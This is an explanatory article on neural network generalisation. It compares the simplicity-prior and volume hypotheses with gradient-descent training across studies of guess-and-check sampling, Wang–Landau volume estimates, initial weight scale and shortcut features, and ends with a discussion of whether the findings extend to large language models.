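Even when the match is close, the remaining differences can matter to someone building a classifier. With one variant of SGD, increasing the batch from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks generalise at all, where chance would give 50% error, from how to make a good network better. They claim that the prior answers only the first question.

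### Changing the prior and training again

The tanh networks from the previous section allow a more direct test, because the size of their initial weights changes the prior. For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained the networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64.

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training labels. A learner that picked one uniformly at random would get about half the test inputs wrong. On simple targets, networks that started at weight scale 1 did much better, and those that started at scale 8 did better than random picking but worse than the scale-1 networks. The scale-1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions doesn't help.

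Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained functions from the untrained networks. If the functions at level K that come closest to the target have an error rate ε(K), each fits m examples with probability about (1 − ε(K))^m. Multiplying by the complexity distribution gives

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

The prediction captured the main trends for both weight scales and for different amounts of data.

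In another test, they discarded every trained network whose function was more complex than a chosen limit. As they raised the limit, the uniform learner's error increased steadily, but the error of the scale-1 networks hardly changed because they rarely computed the complex functions, though they could.

The experiment can't completely separate the effect of the prior from that of training. SGD may also move differently when the initial weights are large, because a small change in a weight has little effect on a tanh unit whose output is already close to −1 or 1. The successful prediction from P(K) is evidence that the prior accounts for much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

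### Guess-and-check with a handful of images

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first used a toy example to show that networks can fit the training data and still generalise badly. By adding a penalty for correct answers on five test points, they made SGD find networks that fit 11 training examples but failed on those points. Ordinary SGD didn't find such networks. The team then trained networks without gradients, including by guess-and-check, and concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space.

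In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to the initial weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Initial weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1, as in the 2023 study | 83.6% |
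| SGD | Standard, smaller weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 give a network very large outputs, so the loss is almost zero once the network labels every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary between the classes away from the training images. Guess-and-check doesn't benefit from smaller weights, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change any label.

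Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, and it improved almost all of them. Since SGD consistently finds better networks than random sampling does, they concluded that the best functions occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data.

How much the architecture explains here depends on whether we measure accuracy above chance or error rate. Chance accuracy is 50%. Well-initialised SGD beats it by 46 percentage points, and guess-and-check beats it by 33. But guess-and-check has an error rate of 17.2%, more than four times SGD's 3.7%.

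Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same. Making them deeper hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made no difference. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth, at these sample sizes, to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, where the layers are matrices multiplied together, so neither pattern holds in general.

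All of Peleg and Hein's tests used two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of attempts guess-and-check needs grows exponentially with the number of images. A uniformly random function fits 16 two-class labels about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels about once in four billion.

### Estimating volumes with hundreds of images

Methods from statistical physics can estimate these volumes without sampling random weights until some happen to fit the training data. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used one such method on a small network that had to separate points on spirals. Among the networks that fit the training points, those that filled most of the volume had very high test accuracy. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more models and larger training sets.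 They report that in many of these models, typical weights with a low training loss did as well as or better on new data than weights found by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko noticed that these favourable results came from large training sets, while Peleg and Hein's unfavourable ones came from tiny sets. They therefore tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so weight space was finite. The base network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

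They wanted g(A, Q), the number of settings that give training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it with a random walk:

1. Flip a few weights, usually three to nine, and measure the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old accuracies) / g(new accuracies), using the current estimates, or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor, which starts at about 2.718.
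4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is very close to 1.

If a thousand times as many settings gave 70% test accuracy as gave 75%, an ordinary random walk would visit 70% a thousand times as often. This walk visits both equally often only when its estimate for 70% is a thousand times its estimate for 75%, so equal visits mean that the estimates have the right ratios.

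To save time, the study covered only the top six values of training accuracy and a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. It also split this range among several walks that exchanged settings. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The table gives the most common test accuracy among parameter settings that fit every training image, followed by the average test accuracy after gradient descent on all the training images at once. The volume of these settings falls so quickly on either side of the most common accuracy that picking settings at random until one fits would almost certainly give an accuracy close to it. Guessing labels at random would give 10% accuracy.

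| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

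For the base network on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent narrows from 30.2 points to 13.5. All six gaps are smaller with 600 images than with 30, although the gap for the deeper MNIST network widens from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600. Training the networks with SGD on small batches gave a smaller gap in most cases, but in three of the six networks the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images.

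The volume curves also narrowed around their peaks as the training set grew, which means networks that fit more data differ less in how well they generalise.

### What the narrowing gap supports

These results show that the architecture and the data together can produce good generalisation without gradient descent. For the base MNIST network, random sampling achieves 38% of gradient descent's above-chance accuracy with 30 images and 83% with 600.

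The accuracy gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so error rates are a useful check. On MNIST, the base network's random samples make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, but gradient descent was no more accurate with 600 images than with 300, so part of the fall reflects its failure to improve with more data. Networks with two-valued weights are awkward to train by gradient descent, and Peleg and Hein's experiments show how a poor setup can make SGD look like random sampling.

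Random sampling also uses data less efficiently than gradient descent. The base network's typical random sample is less accurate with 600 MNIST images than gradient descent is with 300.

Pakman and his co-authors think the narrowing probably resolves the conflict between Peleg and Hein and Yang's group. But the gaps remain at 600 images, so the evidence that they close with larger sets comes from Yang's experiments, which used different methods and conditions. Yang's group also looked at weights with a low training loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted any network with the right labels. A low loss usually requires confident answers as well as correct ones, which might favour better networks. This can't explain the whole gap, because Peleg and Hein also compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for scale, and SGD still did better.

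Even if a trained network has the same test accuracy as randomly sampled networks that fit the data, it may not be typical of them. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared sampled and trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. After both had memorised additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, fell to about 75%.

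*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also argues that volume is not a basic explanation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the test data, so saying that good functions fill most of the space partly restates what we want to explain. A simplicity bias can be measured before anyone chooses a task. If the task has a simple rule, the large volume of good solutions follows from that bias.

### The bias that training adds

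Gradient descent can favor simple functions for reasons unrelated to P(f). Suppose two input numbers always have the same sign as the correct answer, but one is always 10 or −10 and the other 1 or −1. A model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If we draw the weights at random, the larger number typically contributes ten times as much to the sum. If we start both weights at zero and use gradient descent, each step changes a weight in proportion to its input. The larger number then gets a weight ten times as large and contributes a hundred times as much, so training has strengthened a preference that was already present in the random model.

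Unlike guess-and-check, SGD also learns in stages. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity, starting with one close to a linear rule, and keeps much of that rule to the end. If a simple rule comes close to fitting the data, SGD may therefore find it early and then add corrections, whatever the volume of the final function.

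Das and colleagues measured how much a network's initial weights still matter after training. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on small colour photographs and varied only the scale of the initial weights. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps), test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network labelled over 99.5% of the training images correctly. Training this way for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread.

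This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SGD chooses functions in proportion to P(f). The networks used batch normalisation, which should cancel the effect of weight size on random networks much as layer normalisation does. P(f) should then be nearly the same at every weight scale, and if the claim were right, accuracy should be too.

Other training procedures reduced or removed the dependence on the scale of the initial weights. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the spread was 4.3 points at the same batch size. A standard SGD recipe with larger steps, a penalty on large weights and altered copies of the images reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the prior after training has filtered it. They measured only the effect of the initial scale, so a network that no longer depends on that scale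 may still retain the bias of its architecture.

### When simplicity misleads

A simple function that fits the training data can still be wrong. Suppose we train a network to copy binary numbers but show it only odd numbers, which all end in 1. For the last digit, "always print 1" fits the data as well as "copy the last digit" does, and it is simpler. A network that learns the simpler rule will fail on every even number. More training on odd numbers can't correct the mistake, because both rules fit all of them.

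Shah and colleagues studied such failures in 2020, in work that Paren also summarises, and found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest useful feature and ignore more complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. This made the networks more vulnerable to changes in the data, and common remedies such as combining several networks did little to help. If a simple feature sometimes gives the wrong training label, a posterior restricted to perfect fits would rule out functions that use only that feature. It would still allow a function that combines the feature with a list of exceptions, which might do badly on new data.

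#### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use by treating learning as compression. A model that costs L bits to describe and wastes D bits per label has a total cost of

L + N × D

for N training examples, apart from a part that is the same for every model. The prediction is that the network learns the model with the lowest total. This is close to choosing the most probable function in a posterior with prior 2^−L, except that the data penalise wrong or uncertain predictions instead of excluding them.

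Their test images are handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether a digit is smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit is a simple clue that becomes unreliable when conditions change. The shape is more complex but always relevant. A third clue is a small watermark from a set of arbitrary patterns, which helps on familiar data but takes many bits to memorise. Some invented costs show how the choice changes:

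| Model | Description, L | Wasted bits per label, D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.3 | below 4,500 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | between 4,500 and 90,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,000 | 0 | above 90,000 |

With little data, the preference for simplicity leads the network to rely on the unreliable colour, and more examples help. With a moderate amount, the same preference keeps it from memorising the watermarks. With a great deal of data, memorising the watermarks improves accuracy enough to outweigh the added complexity, and the network may fail where the watermarks are different. Marty and colleagues report that trained networks moved through the solutions in the predicted order.

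The description length used here isn't an independent measure of simplicity, because it depends on the learning algorithm. It is estimated from how well a learner predicts new labels as it receives more data, so a feature that a network learns quickly gets a short description. Its agreement with the results shows that it can predict which feature a network will use, but not that networks are biased towards short programs in general.

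#### Complex features that a network doesn't learn

Paren studied a harder kind of feature, in which the label is the parity of a hidden set of about half of the d input bits. A learner has to identify the set. With 20 bits there are 184,756 possible sets, so the difficulty rises quickly with d. Paren could also make the feature noisy by flipping a chosen share of the labels.

Small transformers were less easily misled by noise than multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of fully connected layers. But the transformers had trouble with large parities, even when these predicted the label well and there was plenty of data. The perceptrons kept improving on complex features as the data grew. Paren attributes this trade-off to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times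 as many weights, a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting.

With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformers more distinct examples sometimes slowed learning so much that their final accuracy fell. Accuracy on the training data was also low, so the networks hadn't yet found a function that fit. When Paren increased the steps along with the data, the slowdown became smaller but didn't disappear.

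The posterior covers only networks that already fit the training data, so it can't describe this failure. An explanation based on P(f) therefore needs a separate account of whether training will fit the data in the time available.

### From small networks to language models

The direct comparisons between training and random sampling all use small networks on simple tasks. Mingard and colleagues' largest training set had 45,000 film reviews, but they tested on only 50 and approximated the posterior. Guess-and-check has been practical only up to a few dozen examples, and Wang–Landau estimates only up to 600.

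These methods don't simply scale up to a large language model. Sampling takes too much compute, and a language model can't predict its training text without error, because the same words can continue in several ways. The rule that keeps only functions that fit perfectly would leave none, so the posterior has to weight each function by how well it predicts the text. Nobody has measured whether training a large language model follows such a posterior.

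Some related evidence involves language models. Teney and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 used only random weights. Urdshals and colleagues' rounding experiments used trained models, but they tested how compressible those models are, not how likely training was to find them. Das and colleagues cite studies in which the random seed affected the training of language models. Those studies show that the starting point can matter for language models too, but not that the results follow P(f).

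The experiments on coloured digits and parity show that a network can rely on a simple feature even when it is unreliable, or fail to learn a complex one. These results are a reason to look for similar failures in large language models, but a weaker basis for predicting them. Large language models train on much more data and can use many more features, so their failures have to be tested directly.
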